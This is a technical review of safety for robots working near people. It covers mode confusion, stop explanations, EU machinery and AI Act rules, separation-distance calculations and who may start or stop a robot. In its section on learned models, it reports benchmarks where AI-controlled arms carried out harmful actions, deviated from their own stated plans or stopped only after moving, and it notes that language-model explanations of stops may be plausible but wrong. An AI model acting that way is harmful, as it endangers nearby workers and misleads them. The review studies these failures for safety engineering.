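Even with the headset, people misjudged about one motion in four and took 12 seconds on average. That may be acceptable for an operator approving a plan before the arm starts, but it is far too slow for a worker beside a moving arm. Participants could also walk around the robot to see the plan from other sides, which is safe only while the arm is still. They had no other work to do, and nobody was in the arm's path.

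The headset's graphics also filled only a small part of the wearer's view, and it drew virtual objects in front of real ones that should have hidden them. Some participants noticed that the virtual arm did not line up with the real one. A misplaced preview could lead someone to put a hand where the arm will go. Bystanders are also the least likely to be wearing a headset, though they know less than anyone about the robot's plans.

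*Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes augmented reality as the usual choice when the robot is in sight, and virtual reality, which replaces the whole view, as the usual choice when the robot is out of sight or absent. An operator on the floor would therefore normally use augmented reality, and a remote supervisor would normally use virtual reality. *Mirror Skin* (2025) uses the robot's own surface to display where it plans to touch someone, so the person doesn't need a headset but must still be able to see the robot.

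In *Improving Human Legibility in Collaborative Robot Tasks through Augmented Reality*, Tung, Luebbers and colleagues (2023) propose a way to help robots predict what people will do, rather than the other way round. A headset would show people virtual barriers that steer their reaching and walking, so that the robot can predict their goals sooner. They planned experiments at a table and in a simulated warehouse but reported no results. Virtual barriers can't physically stop people, so the robot still has to cope with anyone who crosses them.

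### A waiting robot that looks switched off

Mode confusion occurs when a person believes that a machine is in one mode while it is in another. Suppose a robot arm at a packing bench has finished a tray and is waiting for the next. Because the arm is silent and still, the packer assumes that someone has switched it off for the break. She is reaching under the gripper for a fallen label when a sensor detects the next tray and the arm comes down.

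Nothing in this case has broken, and nobody has given a wrong command. The packer has misread the robot's stillness, which can have several causes:

| Why the robot is still | Power to the motors | What can set it moving |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has switched it off and locked the supply | Off | Someone unlocks the supply and starts the robot |
| Emergency stop | Off | Someone releases the device and gives a separate start command |
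| Protective stop with automatic restart | On or off, depending on the design | The person leaves the protected zone |
| Pause | Usually on | An operator, who may be in another room, resumes the task |
| Waiting for a part or a message | On | The part or message arrives |

In the last three rows, the robot can start without anyone beside it touching a control. A useful signal would therefore distinguish "may start by itself" from "cannot start until someone here acts". An unlit lamp is a poor way to show that a robot is off, because a lamp with a broken bulb looks the same. A small, regular movement or a pulsing light could show that a waiting robot is live, if people have learnt what it means.

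A humanoid robot that needs power to balance must be on if it is standing without support. An engineer would know this, but a visitor may assume that a motionless robot is off.

Mode confusion also affects moving robots. An arm may run slowly and gently around people, then switch to a faster mode that is safe only when they keep out. A person who misses the switch may stand too close. Guertler and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 mentions a visual indicator as one way to mark this transition. They also report that people in workplaces often confuse collaborative robots with ordinary industrial ones, and that some firms convert industrial robots for shared work without suitable safeguards. In such a workplace, an indicator would mean little to someone who believes the arm is always in its gentle mode.

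### Explaining stops, failures and refusals

When a robot stops unexpectedly, the people nearby have to decide whether to wait, walk away, clear a jam or call a technician. An error number helps only the technician. A message such as "Stopped: person in left zone. Will restart when the zone is clear" gives the cause of the stop and the condition for restarting. The restart condition matters more for safety, because it warns the person that leaving the zone will restart the robot.

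A message explaining why a robot stopped has to come from a reliable source. If a laser scanner triggered the stop, the safety controller has a record of it and can drive the display directly. A language model that writes an explanation afterwards may give a plausible but wrong cause, and a worker who believes it may reach in to clear a jam that doesn't exist. A related problem is that a learned model's stated plan may not match its actions.

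A robot that refuses a request should also explain why. Wang, Phatak and colleagues point out that people who overestimate a robot's field of view may ask it to handle objects that it can't see. If the robot only refuses, the person may repeat the command or assume that the robot is broken. If it adds that the object is out of view, the person can move the object. But an explanation can also lead someone to work around a limit, for example by holding a part in place after the robot has refused to grip it. When a refusal protects someone, the robot should tell that person what they must not do.

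Survey respondents expected a robot that collided with someone to acknowledge the contact, assess the situation and then respond, for example by moving back or calling for help. They wanted it to say whether the contact was intentional and what it would do next. The person needs to know whether the robot is about to move again before hearing any apology, particularly if it has trapped her hand.

Some respondents also wanted a robot to explain its reasoning for any action on request. Prather and Keller agree that this would be ideal for clear communication but doubt that it should be part of a minimum requirement. For the safety of people near the robot, a short, accurate explanation of why it has stopped is more useful than a long account of its general reasoning, because they have to act on it immediately.

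### Humanlike robots and overtrust

Overtrust means relying on a robot for more than it can do. A person might assume that a robot with eyes can see her, or that a robot that answers questions fluently will understand a shouted "careful". In the IEEE survey, all but one respondent agreed that a robot's appearance affects communication. When asked how, they most often said that a humanlike appearance leads people to overestimate today's humanoids. People credit them with better movement, awareness, reasoning and reliability than they have, and think standing near them is safer than it is.

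This is a reasonable worry, but the survey is weak evidence for it. Respondents gave their opinions of how other people react. They were also asked how a humanoid's appearance can lead to incorrect assumptions about its capabilities, which presupposes that it can. To measure overtrust, researchers would have to vary a robot's appearance or fluency while keeping its abilities the same, then record how close people stand, how often they check on it and how late they intervene.

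A good impression of a robot does not necessarily make people less vigilant. In the earlier experiment on correcting a robot arm, people interfered more often with the competent arm than with the incompetent one. The arm had no face or voice, so the result may not apply to humanoids.

Prather and Keller recommend that a robot's appearance should match its real abilities. They also advise designers to make communication as humanlike as possible, so that untrained people understand it intuitively. These recommendations can conflict. A robot that greets a visitor, turns its head and says "I see you" is easy to understand, but it also suggests that it will notice if she trips. If it can't, these friendly signals are more dangerous than less humanlike ones.

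Designers can reduce the conflict by using humanlike signals only for abilities they have tested, and by making limits visible. The deeper eye sockets in the vision experiment were a humanlike feature used to show what the robot can't see. Training helps regular staff, but visitors usually have only the robot's appearance and behaviour to go by.

### The legal duty to communicate planned actions

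The European Union's Machinery Regulation will make some of this communication compulsory from 20 January 2027. Section 1.1.6 of Annex III requires manufacturers to minimise operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, taking into account a list of ergonomic principles. Under point (g), they must, where relevant, adapt certain machines to respond to people appropriately, for example through words, gestures, facial expressions or body movement, and to communicate planned actions to operators "in a comprehensible manner". The text doesn't prescribe a channel for communicating plans, so either a screen or a spoken announcement could qualify.

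The duty applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. It doesn't cover an arm that repeats a fixed program, even if the arm's movements are hard to predict. The Regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", so manufacturers may dispute whether the term covers a learned model that stops changing after training.

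Point (g) requires the robot to communicate its plans only to operators, whom the Regulation defines as those who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A technician who cleans the gripper is therefore an operator, but a packer who walks past the robot is not. If the packer enters the danger zone, she becomes an "exposed person", but the robot still doesn't have to communicate its plans to her.

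Point (g) also does not set a minimum warning time or a test of whether people understand the message. Other provisions require that information for controlling a machine be unambiguous and not overload the operator. Where a fault in an unsupervised machine could endanger people, the machine must give a suitable sound or light signal. Warning devices must be easy to perceive, and operators must be able to check at any time that the devices work.

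A manufacturer also cannot substitute signals for other protection. The Regulation requires manufacturers to first remove the hazard or minimise the risk through design, then protect people against the remaining risks, and only then inform them of any risks that are left. For example, a manufacturer that can keep the arm from striking the packer is not allowed to fit a warning light instead.

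## Limits on robots that a learned model controls

Telling people what a robot will do next works only if the robot has a settled plan and follows it. A programmed arm does, because an engineer wrote its next movement in advance, but a learned model's behaviour comes from training on data, so nobody has written down what it will do next. The same instruction can produce different movements on different runs, a small shift of the camera can change what the arm does, and the arm may not follow the model's own written plan.

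### From an instruction to a batch of movements

Many recent robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Some systems add a second model that directs the first. In Google DeepMind's version, a reasoning model plans the steps of a task and an action model converts each step into movement (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

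Action models usually produce a chunk, a short sequence of future movements based on a single set of images. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) describes one common type of model, which starts from random noise and reshapes it in several small steps into a sequence of movements. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, often about half, and then the model generates a new one from new images.

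Because each chunk starts from different noise, two runs from the same position can differ. The arm might pass to the left of a box on one run and to the right on the next. Reusing the same noise wouldn't make the robot fully repeatable, since two camera images are never exactly alike.

The robot can also be slow to react. Suppose it makes 50 movements a second and carries out 25 before it switches to a new chunk. The last of those movements relies on images that are half a second old, plus the time the model took to compute the chunk. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* cites a speed-optimised version of OpenVLA, an open model, that needed at least 321 milliseconds on a data-centre chip. With that delay, the images would be about 0.8 seconds old, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would have moved 1.3 metres since the camera captured the images.

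Within a chunk, the model does little to correct for this. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) found that the movements in a chunk all draw on the images and instruction in much the same way, which limits how well they adapt to a changing scene. Replanning more often makes the robot more responsive but, as *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) points out, it takes more computing and adds more transitions between independently generated chunks. To someone nearby, the robot can seem to change its plan suddenly at these transitions.

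### Small changes in the scene

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models on simulated tabletop tasks, changing one aspect of the scene at a time. These are the success rates for three of the models:

| Model | Original scene | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | New background | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 78.5% | 61.0% |
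| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 92.4% | 81.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 80.0% | 71.8% |

A packer who has watched an arm work well all week therefore can't assume it will work well after someone bumps the camera stand. A camera on the arm's wrist helps. In tests by Fei and colleagues, a version of OpenVLA-OFT without one succeeded in only 16.8% of tasks after the main camera moved. These tests measured success rather than safety, and a failed task may be harmless if the arm closes its gripper on air.

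The models still performed fairly well when their instructions were reworded, apparently because the words had little effect on their actions. OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well on one group of tasks with no instruction. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the model tended to fetch the soup anyway. An operator who changes an order may see the robot carry on with the old one.

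Newer models have different weaknesses. *Colosseum V2* (2026) reports that rewording the instruction cut the success rate of π0.5, the successor to π0, by 63.6% on two-armed tasks, and random English words cut it by 91.2%. So π0.5 responds to language but performs poorly when the phrasing is unfamiliar. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) handled changes in lighting and texture well, but its success rate fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved.

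### When the action departs from the plan

Some models write out a plan before the robot moves. A manufacturer might want to show this plan to people nearby, but the robot doesn't always follow it. In one example from *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model's plan was to pick up a can of soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese. On one set of familiar tasks, the model's written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements.

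Training doesn't force the robot's movements to match the model's plan. According to *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026), the part of the model that controls movement usually receives the images and the instruction directly, so it can learn to act without relying on the plan. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) adds that existing models mostly learn the link between reasoning and movement from demonstrations, with no explicit training objective to enforce it.

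Wu and colleagues' remedy is to generate several possible movements, simulate each one, and have another model choose the one whose outcome best fits the plan. This improved success by 8% even on familiar tasks. Their experiments used a simulator to predict the outcomes, but a robot in a warehouse would need an accurate model of everything around it. The check also doesn't screen out dangerous plans, and it would make the robot follow them more closely.

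Commercial robots can have a similar mismatch between two models. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (2026) found cases in which a large model interpreted the user correctly, but the smaller model that executes the movement interpreted the large model's output differently. In other cases, the large model turned a remark that wasn't a request into a command and the smaller one carried it out, so a casual comment near such a robot could make it move.

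### Judging physical danger

A model might still be safe to work beside if it reliably recognised danger. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues tested this in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), using scenarios based on American hospital records. When given a written description and four options, three leading models of the time chose the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse on video, with accuracy 27% and 40% lower for two of them.

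The models also had trouble with the limits of a particular robot body. In one test, a model might be told that the robot could lift no more than 20 kg and then have to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely lift. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of answers broke the stated limit. The test used generated images, and the models only had to point, so it measured judgement rather than what a moving robot would do.

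*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models controlling robot arms in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. Some instructions were harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone in water. Others became dangerous during the task, as when a cat jumped into the basket where the arm was about to put a dumbbell. The study included potential harm, so carrying a cup of milk over a power strip counted as harmful even if nothing spilled. In simulation, the share of harmful runs ranged from 9% for Gemini 4 Argon to 61% for GPT-6 Luna. On the physical arm, it ranged from two of 13 runs each for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to ten of 13 for Grok 4.7.

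These rates show that some current models miss dangers that most adults would notice. The researchers chose the tasks for their hazards, so the rates don't measure how often a robot would cause harm in an ordinary shift.

Some models became too cautious near real people. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely refused tasks involving a simulated person, but neither they nor two other leading models managed to move a cleaver safely around a real hand or pass a real person a small knife. In two runs, the arm rose before the model refused to continue. Refusing is safer than cutting someone, but because the models behaved differently in simulation, simulated tests are a poor guide to how these robots behave around people.

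### Limits that don't depend on the model

Engineers can treat the model's output as a proposal instead of relying on it to be safe. A separate safety function measures what the robot is doing and slows or stops it at a fixed limit. This function needs its own sensors and processor, because a fault in shared parts could cause errors in both the model and the safety function. The safety function's performance level describes how reliably it acts.

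It can limit four things:

- **Speed**: a slower arm gives people more time to move, and halving its speed cuts the energy of its motion to a quarter.
- **Force**: Lasota, Fong and Shah (2017), in *A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, note that ISO/TS 15066 gives separate contact limits for different parts of the body.
- **Space**: the arm may not leave a defined volume. The function has to act early, because an arm that travels 0.3 m while reacting and braking must start to stop at least 0.3 m before the boundary.
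- **Distance**: the robot must keep a minimum gap from people, as in speed and separation monitoring.

A stop at every limit would make for a jerky robot, so designers can add a filter that adjusts the model's commands before they reach the motors. A control barrier function is one way to do this. If h is the distance between person and robot beyond the required minimum, the filter allows only commands that satisfy

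dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α sets how cautious the robot is. If α is 2 per second, the gap may shrink at up to 1 m/s when there is 0.5 m to spare, but at no more than 0.2 m/s when there is 0.1 m. Such a filter usually runs on ordinary software and needs to know where the person is. It makes stops rarer, but it can't replace the safety function.

### The separation distance

According to Lasota and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 also contains the equations for speed and separation monitoring. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

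S = v_p × (t_r + t_b) + v_r × t_r + B + C + Z

Here v_p is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. The reaction time t_r runs from when the person comes within range until the brakes engage. The braking time is t_b, and B is the robot's braking distance. C allows for how far someone can reach in before the sensor detects them, and Z allows for errors in measuring where the person and robot are.

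Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to react, then another 0.3 s and 0.2 m to stop. The two margins add up to 0.2 m.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel until the robot is at rest | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Braking distance | | 0.20 m |
| Intrusion and measurement margins | | 0.20 m |
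| **Total** | | **1.14 m** |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement. Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m, because the person and the robot both keep moving. If the stop signal had to wait 321 milliseconds for a learned model, the distance would grow to almost 2 m.

If a person and a robot must stay 1.14 m apart when the robot moves at full speed, they can't share a packing bench at that speed. A slower robot can come closer. At 0.25 m/s, it could come within about 0.57 m if it stopped in 0.1 s over 0.02 m. For closer work, designers have to rely on force limits.

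The distance can also change as the robot moves. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, describes a system that projects a line of light around the robot and adjusts it to the robot's movements (Fraunhofer's *cognitive robotics and new safety technologies for human robot collaboration*). If someone breaks the line, cameras detect it and the robot slows or stops. The line also shows people where the limit is. Fraunhofer, which developed the system, claims that no other system allows a smaller distance within the standards.

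### What the limits guarantee

If the safety function works and the person moves no faster than assumed, the robot will stop before the person reaches it, whatever the model outputs. For someone running at 3 m/s, the required distance would be 1.70 m instead of 1.14 m. The braking figures must also cover the heaviest load the robot might pick up, since extra weight can lengthen the stop.

If these assumptions hold, a manufacturer can replace the model without recalculating the distance, as long as the new one doesn't change the robot's speed, tools or loads. The limits can also prevent crude errors. In Zhu and colleagues' trials, an arm controlled by Grok 4.7 hit the table and the wrist camera, and a limit on the arm's workspace could have prevented both collisions.

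The limits don't make the robot predictable. An arm that has moved to the right all morning can still swing left within its speed limit, and a worker startled by the movement may step back into the path of a forklift. After a stop, the remaining actions in the chunk may no longer suit the scene, so the controller should discard them and plan again before the robot moves.

These limits also don't cover everything the robot does with what it holds. An arm that moves slowly and stays inside its permitted space can still open its gripper and drop a box on someone's foot. Force limits that make a blunt gripper safe don't make it safe when it holds a knife. A robot can also do the wrong task while staying within its limits. Zhu and colleagues point out that a collision-free path can still end with an electronic device in water.

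### Whether AI belongs inside safety functions

The remaining gaps involve the meaning of a scene, which a laser scanner can't interpret. Some manufacturers therefore want learned models to take part in the safety function itself. According to Mint, the chipmaker Nvidia says its new safety system for humanoids can interpret sensor data about possible hazards, stop the robot when conditions are unsafe and let it keep working otherwise. Fort Robotics, which makes robot controllers, wants to supply robots with trustworthy information about a person's position and pose. Such systems could avoid many needless stops, but neither company's statement included a failure rate.

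The opposing view is that a safety function should be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result, whereas a learned model is right only with some probability. In Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety*, David Brandt, chief technology officer of Teradyne Robotics, gives this as one reason AI is entering robot safety more slowly than other fields. But he also says his company is looking at making AI responsible for virtual fences that the robot can't cross. This is an odd first use of AI in safety, because conventional controls can already check whether an arm has crossed a boundary.

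Whether anyone can show how rarely a function fails matters more than whether the function is deterministic. A learned model with its randomness switched off can make the same mistake every time. A conventional sensor can fail too, but the maker of one 3D ultrasonic sensor gives a dangerous failure rate below 0.15 per million hours in Control Design's *Acoustic and capacitive 3D sensors make their presence felt at Automate*.

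Engineers have no comparable way to calculate a learned model's rate of dangerous failures from the known faults of its parts. To show through testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million hours, they would need about three million hours of testing without a dangerous failure. Running day and night, one robot would take about 342 years to complete those hours, and a thousand robots would take about four months. The tests would also have to cover the conditions in which the robots will work, and a new version of the model could require starting again.

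Benchmarks offer much weaker evidence. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, argues that passing a safety benchmark doesn't certify a whole system or settle what a robot may do at a particular site. For example, in Google DeepMind's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) say that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. But the company's published description of the model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use it for safety-critical work in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

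Zhu and colleagues tested a learned safeguard. A fast model scored the user's instruction, each proposed action, and each release or pour during a longer movement, and blocked anything that scored too low. They also gave the model controlling the robot a written safety policy. The table shows how often harm occurred with and without these measures.

| Controlling model | Simulation, without | Simulation, with | Physical arm, without | Physical arm, with |
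|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The measures reduced harm for every model and added less than 2% to the average running time for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the written policy alone. No harm in 13 runs is compatible with a true harm rate of about one in five. During a long movement, the safeguard checked only releases and pours, so it could miss a hand that entered the arm's path.

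This is good evidence for adding a learned safeguard, but not for removing a conventional one. If a learned model can only add restrictions, a mistake usually causes a needless stop, and the conventional limits still apply. If it can shorten the separation distance or restart the robot when it classifies the area as clear, a mistake can injure someone. Nvidia's system and Gemini Robotics ER 2 are both claimed to be able to relax restrictions in this way, and that ability needs the same proof as any other safety function.

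## Who may command, stop and cancel a robot

A safeguard that can only stop a robot does less harm when it is wrong than one that can also restart it, and the same is true of people. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, only one control station at a time may start or move the robot, but every stop device stays active.

More people can be allowed to stop a robot than to start it because giving more people a start button adds risk, while giving more people a stop button usually reduces it. Suppose three people can each start a robot, and each has a 1% chance per shift of starting it while a colleague is within its reach. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 3%. Now suppose each has a 50% chance of noticing a colleague in danger in time to stop the robot. The colleague's chance of escaping is 50% if one of them has a stop button and 87.5% if all three do. These figures are invented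 and assume that people make mistakes independently, but the pattern holds wherever stopping the robot is itself safe.

The Regulation also gives stop controls priority over start controls and requires each workstation to have a device that stops enough of the machine to make it safe. Starting or restarting a machine must take a deliberate action on a control meant for that purpose. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself only if this doesn't create a hazard.

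### Single point of control

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 defined single point of control as operating a robot so that only one source can start its motion and no other source can override it. For example, a technician who goes in to clear a jam switches the robot to local control and takes the teach pendant, a handheld controller, with her. The panel at the end of the line then cannot start the robot, though its stop button still works.

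The 2011 edition also required that no other source be able to switch the robot out of local control. Without this rule, a colleague in the control room could follow the correct procedure and still take control from the technician and start the robot.

The current edition of Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), has a clause on single point of control (5.7.5), another on local and remote control (5.7.6), and a third on how both apply when someone assembles a robot cell (5.3.5). IDEC, a manufacturer of safety switches, lists 5.3.5 as an addition in this edition. A cell may contain two robots, a conveyor and a press, each with its own panel, so locking out the other controls on one robot doesn't protect a technician if someone else can start the conveyor she is leaning on.

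An annex to the European edition links clause 5.7.5 to the old Machinery Directive's requirements on starting. Once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows the clause can presume that it meets those requirements. But the annex doesn't cover the new Machinery Regulation.

Single point of control limits which station can command the robot but doesn't limit who can use that station, so a visitor could still walk up to the active panel and press start. Keys, access codes and supervision are needed to prevent this.

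### Mode selection

According to ANSI, ISO 10218-1 calls for a mode selector, such as a key switch, that can be locked in each position and allows only one mode per position. ANSI describes three modes: teach (manual), play (automatic) and remote. An access code, or another method that restricts who can use certain functions, may replace the selector.

A technician who takes the key for changing the robot's mode into the cell prevents anyone from switching the robot to automatic while she is inside, unless there is a spare. A code doesn't give her this protection, because a colleague who knows it could change the mode. But a system with personal codes can record who changed the mode, and a manager can withdraw one person's access without changing the lock.

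The Machinery Regulation adds conditions for work with a guard open or a protective device switched off. The selected mode must disable all the others. Hazardous movements must require continuous action on a control and may occur only under reduced-risk conditions. The machine's sensors must not be able to trigger these movements, so a technician who waves a hand in front of a part detector should not start the next cycle.

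### The enabling device

Continuous action usually means holding an enabling device, a switch for people working near a live robot. The common type has three positions and permits motion only while held in the middle one. Releasing the switch or squeezing it hard stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either. After a hard squeeze, the person has to release the switch completely and press it again to restore permission, since relaxing the grip to the middle position isn't enough.

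Holding the switch doesn't move the robot, which needs a separate command to move. The robot's speed is also normally limited to 250 mm per second when someone is working near it in manual mode. At that speed, if the person takes half a second to react and the robot another tenth, the gripper moves 15 cm before it starts to brake. That is enough to trap a hand, so the switch only reduces the danger.

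If several people are using enabling devices, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 allows motion only while all of them hold their switches in the middle position. Each person can therefore prevent movement without being able to command it. This works well for two technicians repairing a gripper, but not for a robot in a shared aisle, because nobody can give every passer-by a switch or expect them to hold it all day.

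### Handing control to another person

None of the clause headings in ISO's standard mentions handing control from one person to another, though this happens at every change of shift. A handover can go wrong by leaving two people in control or by leaving nobody in control. Having nobody in control is safe if the robot is standing still, so the order of the steps should make that the only possible error:

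1. The outgoing operator halts the robot and tells her colleague what it is holding, which task it has paused and which safeguards are off.
2. She gives up control, after which no station can start the robot.
3. Her colleague takes control by a deliberate action, from a place where he can see the danger zone.
4. The station shows that he is now in control, and he gives a new start command.

If a message goes missing between the second and third steps, the robot stays where it is. If the colleague could take control before the operator gave it up, both stations might be active for a moment.

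If a task is still paused when another operator takes over, that operator may press start intending to begin a new job and restart the paused one instead. The robot should therefore show any stored task and prompt the operator to resume or cancel it before accepting a start command.

### Reset after a stop

A reset clears a stop so that the machine can accept a start command again. After an emergency stop, the reset comes between releasing the stop device and starting the robot. ISO 13849-1 requires a manual reset to be deliberate, to work only if all the safety functions are operating, and not to set anything moving by itself. The reset control must be outside the danger zone, with a good view into it.

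The view from the reset button matters because many sensors detect people only as they enter. Suppose a light curtain across a doorway stops the robot when a cleaner walks through. Once she is inside, the curtain is clear again, and if the system reset itself, the robot could start with her next to it. Where a machine hides part of the zone, designers can add a second reset button in the hidden area. Someone must press that button first, then walk out and press the outer one within a set time.

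A person needs only to believe that something is wrong to press stop, but must know why the robot stopped and where everyone is to reset it safely. The person who knows both may already have left. A panel that shows which device caused the stop, and when, helps the next person start looking for the reason.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Cutting the power to a humanoid robot on a staircase would not achieve this, because the robot could fall.

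Article 14 gives these abilities to the people whom the organisation using the system has assigned to oversee it. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article gives bystanders a stop button.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the law amending the AI Act took effect on 27 July and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, such as AI that allocates work based on workers' behaviour, and the later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. For robots, the requirements apply only where AI performs a safety function.

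Many robots that run on learned models will therefore not be covered. If a model chooses every movement but conventional controls enforce the speed and distance limits, the model performs no safety function. People near such a robot have to rely on the ordinary rules for stopping machines.

### Conflicting spoken orders

Suppose an operator tells a humanoid to take a tray to the left-hand bench, and a second worker, who needs the tray, tells it to go right. A controller can lock out a control panel, but that wouldn't prevent this conflict because both people gave their instructions by voice.

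When two people give a robot conflicting orders, the choice closest to single point of control is for the robot to obey only the person who holds control and tell the other person who that is. If it obeys the latest order instead, the two people can send it back and forth. If it obeys the more senior person, that person may have just walked in and not know that someone is crouching behind a bench.

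This requires the robot to identify who is speaking. Recognising voices over the noise of a conveyor is difficult, so a microphone that works only while the operator holds down a button would be more reliable. It would also fit the Machinery Regulation better, because the Regulation requires a deliberate action on a control wherever a hazard is involved.

Unlike other commands, "stop" should work for anyone, since anyone may have a good reason to shout it. If one person shouts "stop" and another "carry on", the robot should stop. A speech recogniser can react to "don't stop now" or miss a real shout. Designers should set it to err towards halting the robot, but they should not count it as the emergency stop, because it may still miss a shout.

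Prather and Keller report that several respondents to the IEEE survey wanted robots to interpret people's commands and to give those nearby an accessible way to halt unwanted behaviour. They also mention people confirming that a robot may proceed with a task. Fewer people should be allowed to confirm than to halt, because a visitor may nod at a waiting robot out of politeness without checking whether anyone is behind it.

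### A remote supervisor who sees less

Prather and Keller expect a remote supervisor's work to depend on how uncertain the robot's surroundings are. Where the routine is predictable and people rarely come near, the supervisor mostly monitors the robot and steps in when something unexpected happens. Where people are often present, the supervisor has to follow a changing scene, diagnose problems quickly, sometimes take over the robot, and coordinate with people beside it, perhaps by speaking through it. They warn that the interface must not overload the supervisor and that the supervisor's involvement must not add hazards.

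The supervisor therefore has the most to do in the places where cameras are most likely to miss someone. Delay makes this worse. With video that is 0.3 seconds old, a supervisor who takes 1 second to react and a command that takes 0.1 seconds to arrive, a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.1 metres before it begins to brake.

The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that limits the supervisor to starting the machine, stopping it, or moving it to a safe position. The function must allow these actions only while the supervisor can see the area where the machine travels and works, either directly or indirectly, such as through cameras. The rule doesn't apply to an arm bolted to the floor, though a remote supervisor of an arm has the same blind spots.

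A harder case is when the supervisor and someone beside the robot disagree. Suppose a packer stops a cart because a colleague has dropped something under it, but the supervisor sees an empty aisle and wants the cart to move on. The supervisor may know something the packer doesn't, for example that the cart is blocking an ambulance bay. That is a reason to speak to the packer, but not to restart the cart over her objection, because the supervisor can't rule out the danger she has seen.

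Requiring a person on site for every restart would be expensive at night, when a passer-by might halt a cart and leave. The requirement could instead depend on the kind of stop. Someone has to release an emergency stop device by hand, so a person will be beside the robot anyway. A pause needs no manual release, so a supervisor with a full view of the area could resume the task remotely.

### Whether anyone may stop the robot

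The first person to see a danger may be a cleaner, a driver or a child, and it may be too late by the time they find the operator. The Machinery Regulation requires emergency stop devices to be easy to identify, see and reach, and doesn't reserve them for operators. But it doesn't guarantee that a passer-by will have one within reach.

A rough calculation shows how strong the case for stopping is. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the cost of the injury and *c* the cost of a needless stop. If stopping always prevents the injury, it is worthwhile when

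p × L > c

If a needless stop costs €10 in lost work and an injury would cost €50,000, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of injury is above one in 5,000. An untrained person doesn't need to be a good judge of robots to meet that standard, and it would be a mistake to ask them to be sure before they press the stop button.

The result changes if the stop itself can hurt someone. If it does so with probability *q*, and the injury is equally serious, the condition becomes

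p > q + c ÷ L

With *q* at 1%, stopping is worthwhile only if the chance of injury is above 1.02%, which is 51 times the earlier threshold. The danger of the stop then matters far more than the lost work. It is therefore easy to defend letting anyone cut the power to an arm that holds its position when the power goes off, but not to a humanoid carrying a crate, unless the manufacturer has made that stop safe.

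Nuisance stops also do harm that the €10 doesn't include. Staff who have to restart a robot ten times a day may cover the button, move it out of reach or reset the robot without looking. Resetting without looking is the most serious, because the robot can then start moving when it isn't safe. Counting the stops and looking for their causes is a better response than restricting the button. If most stops happen when visitors pass, a barrier or a wider aisle may be enough.

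Some people will misuse a robot's emergency stop. A thief could halt a delivery robot to open it, or a teenager could press the button for fun. Locking the stop would prevent this, but it would also block someone trying to free a trapped hand. A separate lock on the cargo compartment protects the contents and leaves the stop available to everyone. A phone app that let anyone stop the robot would create a bigger problem, because the person pressing the button could be in another country. Remote stops for the public should work only near the robot.

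### Stop buttons on a robot that is dangerous to approach

Respondents to the IEEE survey wanted humanoids to have reliable emergency stops that people nearby can reach. A button on the robot's body moves with the robot, but Prather and Keller point out that it helps only if people can safely touch the robot when they need to stop it. People with some disabilities may not be able to reach the button.

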